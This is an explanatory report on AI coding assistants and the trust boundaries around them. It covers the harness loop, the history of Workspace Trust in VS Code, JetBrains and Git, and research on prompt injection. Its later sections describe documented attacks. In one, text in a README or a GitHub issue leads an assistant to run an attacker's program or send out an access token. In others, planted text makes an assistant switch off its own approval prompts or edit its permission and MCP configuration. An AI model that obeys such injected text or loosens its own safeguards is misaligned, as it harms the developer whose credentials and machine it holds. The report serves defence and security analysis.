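# Trust boundaries between developers and AI coding assistants: workspace isolation, least privilege and threat modelling

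## How does an AI coding assistant act on a developer's machine?

An AI coding assistant is a program that uses a language model to read and edit a software project's files and to run commands. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor, GitLab Duo and GitHub Copilot are examples. The model itself only produces text. A program around it, which vendors call the harness, turns some of that text into actions. For Claude Code, Anthropic lists what the harness supplies: file access, the running of shell commands, permission checks, and the loop that strings actions together. (The shell is the command line, where a developer starts other programs by typing their names.)

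Earlier code completion tools propose the next few lines at the cursor, and nothing runs until the developer accepts them and starts the program. In *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, Gumbley and Ryan contrast such tools with assistants that execute commands, modify files, install other people's packages and call outside services. These assistants usually work on the developer's own computer, but Microsoft's *Visual Studio April Update* (2026) describes sessions that a developer starts from the editor and that run on remote infrastructure. A remote assistant works on its own copy of the project, so it cannot reach the private files on the developer's laptop unless someone sends them, but it can still use any credentials on the remote machine.

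Calling a coding assistant "local" can be misleading, because the model often runs elsewhere. Microsoft's *Choose an agent harness* points out that a session that edits files and runs commands on the developer's machine can still send its model requests to a hosted service.

The workspace is the folder that the developer opens, with everything in it. Microsoft's *What is a VS Code "workspace"?* allows for several folders in one window, but one is the usual case. The host is the computer on which the assistant runs, including everything outside the workspace. A trust boundary is a line across which data or commands pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* lists four in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor: the workspace, the publishers of editor extensions, the network domains from which an assistant may fetch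 pages, and MCP servers. For the workspace, a feature called Workspace Trust prompts the developer to decide whether to trust the folder's authors. An MCP server is a helper program that gives an assistant extra tools, such as access to a database or an issue tracker, through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol.

Prompt injection attacks these trust boundaries through the model. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines it as instructions that someone places in external content to make the model do something the user did not ask for.

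### One request, from the clone to the fixed test

Suppose a developer clones an open-source library, copying its files and their history from a public server into a folder, and one of the library's tests fails. The developer starts an assistant in the folder and types "fix the failing test". Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the likely steps for almost the same request. The assistant runs the test suite, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's command-line assistant, gives the clearest explanation of the underlying mechanics.

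Before the model receives the developer's request, the local program assembles a prompt. In Codex, this contains general instructions and a description of each tool the model may request: a shell, a planning tool, web search, and whatever the developer's MCP servers add. The program then adds, in order, a message about file permissions and network access, instructions collected from several places, the current folder and type of shell, and the developer's request. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it.

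Some of the text in the prompt may come from the library. Claude Code loads a project's standing instructions for the assistant from a file named CLAUDE.md, and it can read a similar file named AGENTS.md instead. In a cloned library, the people who wrote the code also wrote these files, so a stranger's text can be in the prompt before the assistant has done anything.

The local program sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call. A tool call is a short structured record containing a tool's name and arguments. For the first step here, it would name the shell tool and give the command that starts the tests and the folder to run it in, but the command would not yet have run on the host.

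Next, the local program checks the call against its permission rules. It may show the developer an approval prompt, but in recent versions of Claude Code a classifier reviews most actions by default instead. If the call passes, the local program starts the command as a new process. That process is an ordinary test runner, and it executes the library's code just as it would if the developer had typed the command. In VS Code, the program that coordinates these steps can be a background process named the Agent Host, which keeps working after the developer closes the editor window.

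When the command ends, the local program appends its output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model now has the error message and can request the source file that the message points to. The program appends the file's contents in the same way, followed by the results of the edit and the second test run. Because Bolin's program adds each result at the end, the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. Each result stays in the prompt until the conversation grows so long that the program replaces it with a shorter version. A single request from the developer can involve hundreds of tool calls. The loop stops when the model produces a message for the developer and no further tool call.

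That message is often the least important result. The edits are already on the disk, where they can trigger programs that watch the folder and rebuild the project when files change. By the end, the developer has written only one line of the context. The rest is the vendor's instructions, perhaps the maintainers' standing instructions, source code, comments, and error text printed by the library's code.

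### What the assistant can reach

An operating system decides what a process may do mainly based on the account that started it. If the developer's account may open a file, a process running under that account needs only the file's name to open it too. The system doesn't record whether the request originated with the developer, the model, or a comment in a library. Microsoft's *Secure AI-assisted development in VS Code* states that development tasks operate with the same permissions as the user. Anthropic's guide likewise states that Claude Code can run any command that the developer could run.

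The most concrete inventory is GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools*, which covers assistants that run locally without a container around them. Taken together with Microsoft's pages, it gives roughly this list:

- Files outside the project. GitLab's built-in file tools stay inside the repository and skip files that the project's ignore list excludes. Shell commands can read all of them, including the ignored ones, and ignored files are a common place for passwords.
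- Environment variables, the named values that a shell passes to each program it starts. GitLab withholds three of its own access tokens and nothing else, so a cloud provider's key in the same shell session is available.
- SSH keys and cloud tokens. An SSH key is usually a file in the developer's home directory that opens a connection to a server or a code-hosting site without a password. Cloud command-line tools leave comparable files behind after a login.
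- The network. A command can download a package, upload a file, or call any service that the workstation can reach.
- Services on the machine itself, such as a test database or a development web server. Many of them have weak passwords or none, since their owners expected only local programs to connect.

The first item matters most in practice because it shows that a restriction on one tool tells you little about what the assistant as a whole can do. In VS Code, too, the built-in file tools keep to the workspace, while terminal commands run with the user's privileges. If a rule forbids the file tool from opening a key, a shell command can still print that key unless a sandbox stops it. A sandbox is a set of limits on a process, enforced by something outside the model.

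MCP servers are separate programs that further extend what an assistant can reach. Microsoft warns that they can access all files on the machine and execute arbitrary code. Codex sandboxes its own shell tool but not tools from MCP servers, which must supply their own safeguards. Products also differ in their starting settings. By default, Cursor's own tools can make network requests only to GitHub, direct links and web search providers, whereas GitLab lists network requests from the workstation among the things its assistant can do. An assistant's capabilities therefore depend on the product and its configuration, and a developer has to check both.

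An assistant running on a developer's machine can also affect systems beyond it. Developers hold unusually wide access rights, as Gumbley and Ryan stress, and a compromised assistant can move from a laptop to the production systems that the laptop can administer. Even without an attack, an assistant can cause harm. Microsoft's examples of unwanted actions include creating cloud resources, pushing code to a remote repository, and calling a service that triggers a deployment or a payment. Secrets can also leak because file contents and terminal output go to the model as context. If a command prints an API key, the next request sends that key to wherever the model runs.

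### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Programmers have faced this difficulty before. In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into a web form field meant for, say, a surname, and the database executes them. Parameterised queries now reliably prevent this by passing the command and the surname separately, so that the database never executes the surname as a command.

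Language models have no equivalent. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in this process marks some tokens as instructions and others as data. Developers can label the parts and train the model to respect the labels, but in his view both methods add a distinction that the underlying technology does not have.

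Measurements support him, though the first is old for this field. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of 9,160 cases, each with a small stray request. In one case, the model has to judge the sentiment of a sentence about a product launch, which is followed by a request to say what a group of crows is called. If the reply contains the word "murder", the model has answered the question instead of treating it as part of the text. Each stray request was placed once among the instructions and once in the data. Among the cases where the telltale word appeared after the first placement, the score is the share where it was absent after the second. A perfect separator would score 100%. None of the models scored high, and rewording the prompt or training the model further either helped little or made the model less useful.

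Today's models are far stronger than those of 2024, so the scores themselves are out of date. In a newer paper, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which role label surrounds a piece of text. They used identical text under every label so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then tested the classifiers on an ordinary conversation about gardening and found that the style of the text affected the results more than its label did. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with 85% probability under the correct label, 83% with no labels, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's words.

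The assistant may correctly label a source file from the cloned library as tool output, but a comment in that file can still sound like an order from a developer. In 1,000 attempts to make a model send out private data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where their classifiers detected the least confusion of roles to 70% where they detected the most. Models do ignore many injected commands, but nothing guarantees that they will ignore any given one. Measuring role confusion with these classifiers also requires access to a model's internal activity, which outsiders cannot get for the closed models behind many commercial assistants.

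OpenAI has written that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025), even though it sells assistants and would benefit from a solution. The company compares the attack to scams and social engineering, which people get better at defending against but never fully stop.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers named part of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The system had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own system directory, so engineers had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. When one user named the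 billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Each line of the compiler was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the directory it was stored in, without being able to specify which authority it was using for a given file. He called it a "confused deputy" because it acted for two masters and mixed up their powers. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without rights to the billing records could not pass a capability for them.

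A coding assistant can be a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it holds the developer's authority and reads text from people who have none on that machine. If a comment in the cloned library leads it to upload the developer's SSH key, the library's author has used the developer's rights without possessing them. The assistant's case is worse because a stranger's text can also change its task, whereas Hardy's compiler confused only the source of its authority and kept to the task its programmers had set. Capabilities would still limit which files the assistant could touch while carrying out the changed task, but they would not restore the task that the developer gave.

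David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit the consequences with safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. He suggests judging the risk by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. For an unconfined assistant fixing a test on a laptop, those tools include a shell under the developer's own account.

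## What did developer tools assume about the workspace before assistants?

Years before coding assistants arrived, a developer could run a stranger's code just by opening the stranger's project. Editors check code for mistakes, build it, test it and start it under a debugger. Configuration files inside the project control how the editor does this, so whoever writes those files chooses which programs run. In 2021, the makers of two widely used families of editors began asking developers whether they trusted a project before enabling these features, and VS Code now applies the same decision to its assistants.

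### How opening a folder could run code

If the developer has no assistant and opens the cloned library's folder in a 2020 version of VS Code, the library's authors have several ways to start a program on the developer's machine.

Build tasks are the most direct way for a project to run commands on a developer's machine. A VS Code task is a named command in tasks.json, a file in the project's .vscode folder that reaches everyone who clones the project. Most tasks compile or test something when the developer asks, but a task can also start automatically when the folder opens. Microsoft found this option in a group of malicious repositories that fetched an attacker's JavaScript and ran it in memory. Attackers still use the technique, which *Threat Actors Expand Abuse of Microsoft Visual Studio Code* (Xhaflaire, 2026) connects with a campaign that researchers attribute to a group working for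 North Korea. *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (Visual Studio Magazine, 2026) reports that the victims often believed they were completing a technical assignment for a job. On a Mac, the command kept running even if they quit the editor. Users must now agree to trust the folder before the task can run, but VS Code had no such general prompt in 2020.

A linter is a program that checks source code for likely mistakes and breaches of style. Teams want everyone to use the same version, so they often install the linter inside the project, and the editor loads that copy. Doyensec's *Don't Clone That Repo* (2020) recounts how a security reviewer noticed that VS Code had automatically selected the Python environment in a client's project folder. He added a line to that environment's copy of the linter pylint to open the calculator, and the calculator opened,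 which meant an attacker could have run malicious code the same way.

Vulnerability records from the time contain similar cases. OpenCVE's *CVE-2020-1481* (2020) describes a flaw in the extension for ESLint, a JavaScript linter. After a developer opened a project, the flaw could allow code to run when the extension checked source files. OSV's *CVE-2021-28956* (2021) concerns an extension for another linter, Sass Lint, that let a crafted workspace run any program. The maintainer had already stopped supporting that extension, so users were unlikely to get a fix.

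In other cases the developer does start something, but it runs more code than they expected. A debugger configuration can name a task to run before the application launches, usually a build. Dias (2021) points out in *Workspace Trust*, the VS Code team's account of the problem, that such a build can include a step unrelated to building. A commit hook is a script that Git, a version control program, runs when a developer records a change. Cloning a repository does not copy its hooks, so projects usually install them through a setup script, and afterwards an ordinary commit runs them. Some workspace settings contain the path of a program, such as the PHP program that checks PHP files, and a project can change that path to point to its own program. Opening a terminal in the folder may also run the project's code, because some shells read startup files from the current directory.

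Few of these cases are bugs in the usual sense. Dias stresses that the tools were working as designed and that developers wanted the automatic builds, the shared linter and the hooks. Removing these features would have made the editor worse for everyone working on a legitimate project.

### How VS Code came to ask about trust

At first the VS Code team dealt with each danger where it appeared. The extension for Jupyter notebooks (documents that mix text, code and results) warned that JavaScript embedded in a notebook could run. The ESLint extension executed code as soon as the workspace loaded, so the team gave it the product's first modal dialog, which blocks the window until the user answers.

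Dias calls this period a game of "Whack-a-Mole". Each newly discovered danger needed another prompt, so developers saw several with slightly different wording, and answering one did not settle the matter for the rest of the workspace. In July 2021 he wrote that nobody had yet exploited a flaw of this kind through VS Code, because outside experts had reported such flaws in time. This is the vendor's own statement, but it suggests that the team was responding to reported flaws rather than to a wave of attacks.

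The alternative was one decision for the whole folder, which the editor and all extensions could use. Lightrun's *General Discussion on Workspace Trust Feature*, a copy of the team's early proposal on GitHub, uses ESLint as its example. The extension isn't malicious, but it can automatically run a corrupt module in a repository. One commenter objected to letting extensions work in untrusted folders unless their authors opted out, because the author of an abandoned extension never would. The released feature has the stricter default this commenter wanted, so an extension whose author has declared nothing stays off in an untrusted folder, which is right for something like Sass Lint.

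In the VS Code team's first design, folders opened with the risky features off, and the editor asked about trust only when a feature needed it. Until then, it marked the settings icon or showed a small security icon. People ignored this notice in testing, and usage data showed that very few granted trust through it. In user studies, people thought they had broken something and spent their time troubleshooting. A security state that looks like a fault works badly because people will look for any way out of it.

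Version 1.57 of VS Code, released in June 2021, moved the question of trust to the moment a developer opened a new folder, when a modal dialog asked whether they trusted the people who wrote its files. Visual Studio Magazine (2021) reported Microsoft's reasoning that people should decide early and understand what their decision does. The release notes, Visual Studio Code's *May 2021 (version 1.57)* (2021), also present the feature as the remedy for a vulnerability, CVE-2021-34529.

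In January 2026, Daniel Imms, a member of the VS Code team, wrote that he highly doubted the editor would ever open everything with the risky features off, because this would add to the confusion. But according to the June 2026 release notes of Visual Studio Code (2026), new folders now open in Restricted Mode, with a banner across the top and no dialog, so that developers can look at the code before they decide whether to trust it. This is close to the approach that failed in testing five years earlier, although the banner is harder to miss than a mark on an icon. The notes include no figures on whether developers cope better now, and how well they understand the trust question is still disputed.

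### What Restricted Mode turns off

VS Code runs in Restricted Mode when a developer opens a folder they have not trusted. In 2021 this mode disabled or limited tasks, debugging, workspace settings and extensions. VS Code's current user guide, *Workspace Trust*, also lists AI agents and the terminal among the restricted features. Developers can still read, search and edit files, though some language features may be missing.

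VS Code blocks tasks and debugging until the developer trusts the folder. Even listing the project's tasks prompts a request for trust, since finding out which tasks exist can involve running code. VS Code restricts workspace settings more selectively. If a setting could name a program, it ignores the project's value and keeps the developer's own, while harmless settings still apply.

Extensions needed the most work, because the core of the editor has no information about what an extension does with a file. Microsoft published a stable interface for them in Visual Studio Code's *April 2021 (version 1.56)* (2021), one release before Workspace Trust launched. Extension authors use it to declare full, limited or no support for untrusted folders. An extension with limited support can list the settings whose project values VS Code should withhold, check the isTrusted property before doing anything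 risky, and wait for an event that fires when the developer grants trust. The built-in PHP extension uses this interface to ignore an untrusted project's choice of PHP program. Microsoft (2021) added support to its Python extension in the month of the launch.

A folder can also inherit trust from its parent. Interviews had shown that most developers keep their projects under one main folder, so the team let them trust that folder and everything beneath it. Dias describes keeping a trusted folder for source code from Microsoft and a scratch folder, untrusted by default, for everything else. This keeps prompts rare, but it means that how the editor treats a project depends on where the project is on the disk. If Dias cloned a stranger's library into the trusted folder by mistake, it would open with every feature on and no prompt. In June 2026 Microsoft removed a button for trusting the parent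 folder because it looked just like the ordinary trust button and people could easily press it by accident. Developers can still add a parent folder to the list of trusted folders by hand.

VS Code does not always ask whether the developer trusts a workspace. It trusts an empty window by default. It also automatically trusts a GitHub Codespace (a development machine that GitHub hosts) and a running Docker container to which the developer attaches, on the ground that a developer should already have a high level of trust in such managed environments. If a developer adds an untrusted folder to a trusted multi-folder workspace, the whole workspace switches to Restricted Mode, because trust applies to the workspace as a unit.

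### Why the question is about the authors

Dias's reason for the wording is that VS Code cannot determine whether code is malicious, where it came from, or whether the developer intends to contribute to it. The developer usually knows at least whether it came from their own work, their employer, a friend, or somebody on the internet. Anyone who wants to work on a project will also have to run its code eventually, through the package installer, the build or the tests. The developer therefore has to decide whether to trust the people behind it anyway.

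Imms adds a technical reason. The core of VS Code cannot determine what trusting a folder will enable, because each installed extension may respond to the decision differently. A more specific prompt, such as one asking whether a particular script may run, would have to come from each extension, which would bring back separate warnings.

However, the developer answers by judging people once, and that judgement stands in for one about thousands of files. Trustworthy maintainers can still lose control of an account or accept a bad contribution. The question doesn't cover those cases, although a cautious developer can use Restricted Mode to read the code first.

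### JetBrains and Git drew the line differently

JetBrains, which makes IntelliJ IDEA and other development environments, adopted much the same design slightly earlier. The software reseller ComponentSource (2021) listed trusted projects as a new feature of AppCode, another JetBrains product, in March 2021, about three months before Workspace Trust appeared. *Project security*, the current help page for IntelliJ IDEA, says a dialog offers three choices the first time a developer opens a project: preview it in Safe Mode, trust it, or don't open it.

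IntelliJ IDEA gets a project's structure by importing it from a build tool such as Gradle or Maven. Importing can execute build scripts, so Safe Mode skips it. Safe Mode also turns off startup tasks, scripts that run when files change, and all version control features. The developer can still read the source, but loses much of the information about the code that the IDE normally provides.

JetBrains has also tried using evidence of where a project came from. According to its help pages, the 2021 version of PhpStorm, its PHP editor, automatically opened a project in Safe Mode if it came from another machine and already contained JetBrains' own settings folder. The developer could then choose to trust it. However, a developer can list the entire home directory as a trusted location and never see a warning again, and IntelliJ IDEA trusts any project opened from the command line without a graphical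 interface. According to OpenCVE (2025), versions of IntelliJ IDEA before 2025.3 also did not ask for confirmation when opening an untrusted project on a remote machine over SSH.

Git's safe.directory setting has a narrower purpose, and its test doesn't require judging whether anyone is trustworthy. A repository's configuration can name a program for Git to run. For example, the core.fsmonitor setting names a helper that reports which files have changed. On a computer with several users, an attacker could create a repository in a shared directory and wait for someone else to use Git there. Git would then run the attacker's program with the victim's rights.

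In March 2022 Git's developers added a check on who owns the repository's top folder. If someone other than the current user owns it, Git now stops with an error about "dubious ownership" and shows the command that would add the folder to safe.directory, a list of exceptions. Git's *setup*, the note on a later correction, explains that an attacker could bypass the first version of the check by creating the repository inside a folder that the victim owned but the attacker could write to. OSV's *CVE-2022-29187* gives the example of an administrator entering a shared temporary directory. Git's developers fixed this by also checking who owns the repository's internal data.

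Git's ownership check does not protect the developer who cloned the library, because cloned files belong to the account of the person who cloned them, whoever wrote them. Git checks which account on the machine owns the files, while VS Code and JetBrains prompt the developer to decide whether to trust the people who wrote them. A stranger's project can therefore pass Git's check even if the developer would not trust it when prompted by the editor.

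### Five assumptions

These designs rest on five assumptions. Microsoft's designers came close to stating some of them, and the others are inferences from what the tools check and allow.

1. Text is harmless until someone runs it. The designers all but stated this one. Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust Extension Guide* tells authors to consider whether their extension treats anything in the workspace as code. If it never uses the workspace's contents, it probably needs no trust. Restricted Mode exists so that people can browse unfamiliar files safely, which makes sense only if reading them is safe. Dias does mention that attackers can use unusual Unicode characters to disguise malicious code from a reader, but the disguised code still has to run before it does damage.

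2. People write and review project configuration. The designers stated the part about review: the user guide presents Restricted Mode as a time to evaluate unfamiliar code before trusting it. Dias likewise describes risky downloads as code written by a person or an organisation with whom the developer has no relationship. That people also write the configuration on the developer's own side is an inference. In 2021 there was little reason to spell it out, since a developer who found a new task in a trusted project could normally put it down to a colleague, or to a tool that somebody had chosen to run.

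3. The developer sees which file changes, and when. This is an inference from how VS Code stores its decisions. It keeps a list of trusted folders by their paths and does not record what was in them. If tasks.json changes the day after the developer grants trust, the new version is trusted too. The arrangement is reasonable if developers type most changes themselves or receive them from colleagues in a form they can inspect. It was never entirely true, because few people read every file that an update brings in.

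4. One yes-or-no decision per folder is enough, and stays valid. The designers stated the first half openly. In a note to the authors of popular extensions, a member of the Visual Studio Code team described the aim as to "centralize and unify" a single security decision, and Dias promised developers who trust a folder that the editor would not bother them again. That the decision stays valid is an inference from the absence of an expiry date. A developer can withdraw trust, but has to think of doing so.

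Git's developers argued about the same point in 2022. In the mailing-list thread *Limitations of ownership checking fox for CVE-2022-24765*, a contributor warned that a folder on the exception list would stay exempt even if someone later added a malicious core.fsmonitor setting. He preferred that Git show an error only when a repository contained a dangerous setting. Most users would then never need an exception, and a dangerous setting added later would still produce a warning. Git's developers knew of this weakness but chose the broader check.

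5. Whoever starts a command intends its effect. This is an inference, and the designers themselves had reason to doubt it. Workspace Trust is aimed at code that runs automatically, so a command that someone deliberately starts in a trusted folder gets no further question. IntelliJ IDEA goes further when it treats a launch from the command line as grounds for trust. Yet the debugging example shows that Dias knew a developer could press a button for one purpose and set off something else. His team's answer was to ask about the authors beforehand. The extension guide then tells authors that an extension which waits for trust is executing "with the consent of the user".

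The third and fifth assumptions matter most for what the tools do after the dialog is gone. They describe how developers ordinarily worked, and they are the two that nobody at Microsoft or JetBrains seems to have written down as requirements.

### What Workspace Trust never claimed to cover

The Visual Studio Code user guide warns that Workspace Trust does not prevent a malicious extension from executing code and ignoring Restricted Mode. VS Code relies on extension authors to declare what is safe and accepts their declarations without checking them. Dias presented Workspace Trust as a way for "good extensions" to "make good decisions" and left bad ones to a separate effort, which included checks on publishers and digital signatures. A developer can also override an author's declaration and enable an extension in an untrusted folder.

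Restricted Mode does not guarantee protection even against the dangers it addresses. According to the guide, it only "tries to prevent" automatic execution. Askar, a security researcher, found a bug that let an untrusted workspace run code anyway, which Microsoft fixed and rated as moderately severe. Restricted Mode also does not restrict programs outside the editor. If a developer leaves a folder in Restricted Mode but runs the package installer from a separate terminal, the project's code still runs.

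Workspace Trust controls whether a project's code may run. Its largest omission is that, once a developer trusts the workspace, it does not limit which files that code can open or which servers it can contact. Early in 2026 the team was planning to change the default for tasks that start automatically, but Imms cautioned that a developer who trusts a malicious workspace would still be exposed, because trust enables more than tasks. He treated sandboxing as separate work, with an early version that developers had to switch on themselves.

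## Which of these assumptions fail once an assistant reads and writes the workspace?

All five assumptions fail, but for different reasons. In some documented cases, the model followed instructions in text written by a stranger. In others, a bug in the surrounding program was enough, without the model's involvement. Programmers know how to fix such bugs, but nobody has a complete fix for a model that mistakes text for instructions.

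### Text can do harm without running

Developers could safely browse an unfamiliar project in Restricted Mode because an editor only displays code comments and the README, the file that introduces most projects. An assistant copies such text into the model's prompt, where it may work as an instruction. *RCE via Indirect Prompt Injection in VSCode with Github Copilot* (veganmosfet, 2025) describes how text in a README can lead to an attacker's program running on the host when a developer clones the project and asks Copilot to summarise it.

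The text need not be in the workspace. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* recounts tests that The Stack credits to Michael Stepankin, a GitHub researcher. He asked Copilot about the contents of a public issue, which is a bug report or request posted on a project's page. Text in the issue led the assistant to read his GitHub access token from a local file and send it to an outside server without an approval prompt. VS Code had labelled the issue as tool output, but the service behind Copilot merged the labelled messages into one text for the model. Stepankin found that GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 would all follow instructions in tool output instead of the user's request. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted best, but he could still trick it reliably. All three models date from 2025, so his results are weak evidence of how often today's models would comply.

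An ordinary URL-matching mistake helped the token get out. Copilot's tool for fetching web pages skipped its approval prompt for domains that VS Code trusted by default, but it recognised those domains by matching patterns in the address, so an outside address with a trusted name in the wrong place could pass. The VS Code team stopped the tool from using the list of trusted domains, which they had built to protect a different feature, and made it request approval before fetching an address for the first time. According to Microsoft's current guide, VS Code again uses the trusted list to decide whether to request approval for a domain, but it now also shows the developer the fetched content before passing it to the model.

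That step helps only if the developer can see the dangerous part. Hidden instructions for a model only have to reach the prompt, unlike the disguised code that Dias warned about. In *GitHub Copilot*, a post on Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reports a successful test with invisible text, but he found the method unreliable because models often refused and VS Code typically marked the odd characters.

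For files in the workspace, Microsoft advises keeping the assistant off, as Restricted Mode does, until the developer has reviewed the project. This makes reading safe again, but the developer can't ask the assistant to help judge an unfamiliar project. Cursor's *Agent Security* recommends a basic text editor for untrusted projects because Restricted Mode breaks Cursor's AI features. Cursor also leaves Workspace Trust off by default, so most of its users are probably never asked whether they trust a folder.

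### An assistant can write its own permissions

Workspace Trust gave people time to review a project's configuration before it took effect. It did not address configuration that a program writes during another task, after the developer has granted trust.

A flaw in GitHub Copilot, publicly recorded as CVE-2025-53773, let planted text lead Copilot to turn off its approval requests by changing a project setting. The assistant could then run commands freely. Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft was already tracking it and released a fix in its August updates. MITRE's public record, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), lists its severity as 7.8 out of 10.

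Rehberger noticed that Copilot could make other dangerous changes besides editing the approval setting. It could write to tasks.json, the build-task file that had worried the VS Code team in 2021, and add MCP servers. Developers who use several assistants often keep the settings for all of them in the project folder, so one assistant could loosen the limits on another.

Limits on a program mean little if it can edit the file that contains them. Protecting such files has been hard because so many can change what runs. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*, a page that collects public posts about the flaw, includes one from 27 November 2025 in which the security researcher Ari Marzouk says he had bypassed Microsoft's first fix. Microsoft released another fix, under CVE-2025-64660, which concerns the separate files that define a multi-folder workspace and can override its settings. A list of protected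 files has to include every file that can change what runs, and each new feature may add one.

Vendors have mostly settled on asking the developer before an assistant edits sensitive files. GitHub (2025) announced in September that Copilot in VS Code 1.104 would ask for confirmation before changing certain sensitive files, which developers could choose. VS Code had already stopped the assistant from editing files outside the workspace. Cursor lets its assistant edit ordinary workspace files without approval but asks about configuration files. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code in VS Code* describes automatic modes that likewise edit most workspace files without approval, except for protected paths.

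VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes* explains that the confirmation applies to supported edit tools and does not stop every write that a terminal command makes. A developer who has chosen to allow everything, or has saved an approval for that exact file, may also see no prompt. A sandbox can prevent some of these unconfirmed writes by blocking all commands from writing to the file.

### Edits can take effect before review

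Stepankin found that when VS Code asked the developer to keep or undo Copilot's change to a file, the new version was already on disk. Choosing to keep it did nothing, even though the choice suggests that the edit is waiting for a decision. In his test, text in an issue led Copilot to rewrite the entry for an MCP server in the editor's settings. VS Code reloaded the settings at once, and a calculator, his harmless stand-in for an attacker's program, opened before he could respond.

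The assistant saves edits immediately by design, because a test runner reads files from the disk. If every edit waited for review, the developer would have to approve each attempt before the assistant could test it. The design therefore gives up the third assumption, that the developer sees which file changes and when, so that the assistant can repeatedly test and correct its work, which makes it useful.

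Microsoft now says of VS Code that keeping an edit "is not approval before execution". But the VS Code tutorial *Reviewing and controlling agent changes* tells developers that changes "are not saved until you explicitly accept them". Someone who learned from the tutorial could leave a program running that reloads changed files, believing that no unaccepted changes would reach it. Cursor warns users that with automatic reloading on, the assistant's changes may execute before anyone reviews them.

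The display of pending changes can also be incomplete. VS Code tracks edits made through its supported edit tools, but not changes made by a script or terminal command, which the developer has to look for in version control. VS Code can restore the workspace's files to a checkpoint, a snapshot taken before a request to the assistant, but this doesn't undo effects outside the workspace, such as a network request or a deployment.

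Vendors have moved review ahead of saving for particular files. When VS Code prompts the developer about a sensitive file, it does so before saving the edit. Claude Code's Manual mode does this for edits generally, showing the old and proposed versions side by side and waiting for permission. However, Manual mode is no longer the usual starting point, and in Auto mode developers again review most edits after they are saved.

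### A trusted folder changes with the next pull

Cursor used to ask a developer only once to approve each MCP server in a project. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) found that Cursor stored this approval under the server's name and did not check the command behind that name. Anyone with write access to the shared repository could therefore get a harmless command approved and replace it later. When the developer next pulled colleagues' changes, the replacement would reach their machine, and Cursor would run it every time the project opened. The company's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), acknowledged that this happened "without triggering any warning or re-prompt".

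Charikov and colleagues reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't specifically mention the flaw, so the researchers tested the new version and found that any change to the configuration, even an added space, now triggered a new approval prompt.

Three other vendors do not treat similar behaviour as a vulnerability. In February 2026 the security company Mindgard reported it in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes how each tool asks the developer to approve a new folder and afterwards loads whatever configuration the folder contains, including configuration that arrives with a later pull. All three vendors closed the reports. Anthropic replied that trusting a workspace includes trusting its future contents, which developers should check through ordinary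 code review. OpenAI added that more prompts would tire people out, and Google called the behaviour intended.

Mindgard proposes that when the developer grants trust, the assistant compute a fingerprint of each configuration file and of any script the file refers to. If a fingerprint differs at the next start, the assistant would show what changed and who changed it, then ask the developer to grant trust again. Mindgard says Codex already computes a fingerprint of its project configuration but does not use it to withdraw trust. The company replied to OpenAI that such files stay the same for months, so most developers would rarely see the new prompt.

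Mindgard's argument is stronger for files that start programs, because these files rarely change, the damage can be large, and Cursor has shown that the check is practical. Anthropic's reply is persuasive for everything else in the folder. An attacker who can change the configuration can usually change the test suite too, and the assistant will run the tests when the developer asks it to fix a failing one. Fingerprinting the configuration would not detect this, and if every change to the source code triggered a prompt, developers would see one with nearly every pull.

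VS Code's list of trusted folders and Git's list of exceptions already had this weakness, but assistants have made it matter more because they load more kinds of files from the project. Besides the entries for MCP servers, Mindgard found nine other ways to exploit the same gap in Claude Code. In Codex, a project's configuration could influence the sandbox and the approval policy, the safeguards a developer would rely on if the project became malicious.

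Mindgard also cites VS Code as a product that prompts the user again after someone changes an MCP server's configuration. That may no longer be true for servers that a project defines. According to Microsoft's current guide, these servers inherit the workspace's trust decision, and developers should review their configuration before granting trust. If the inherited decision has replaced the separate prompt, VS Code has moved closer to the design that Mindgard criticises.

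### The request and the command can have different authors

Stepankin wanted a summary when he asked the assistant what an issue contained, but the issue's text determined which private file the assistant opened and where it sent the contents. The operating system allowed this because every action ran under his account.

Debugger configurations posed a milder form of this problem, because a careful developer could read their build steps before running them. An assistant may compose a command partway through a task, so the developer cannot review it in advance and can only judge it at an approval prompt, if one appears.

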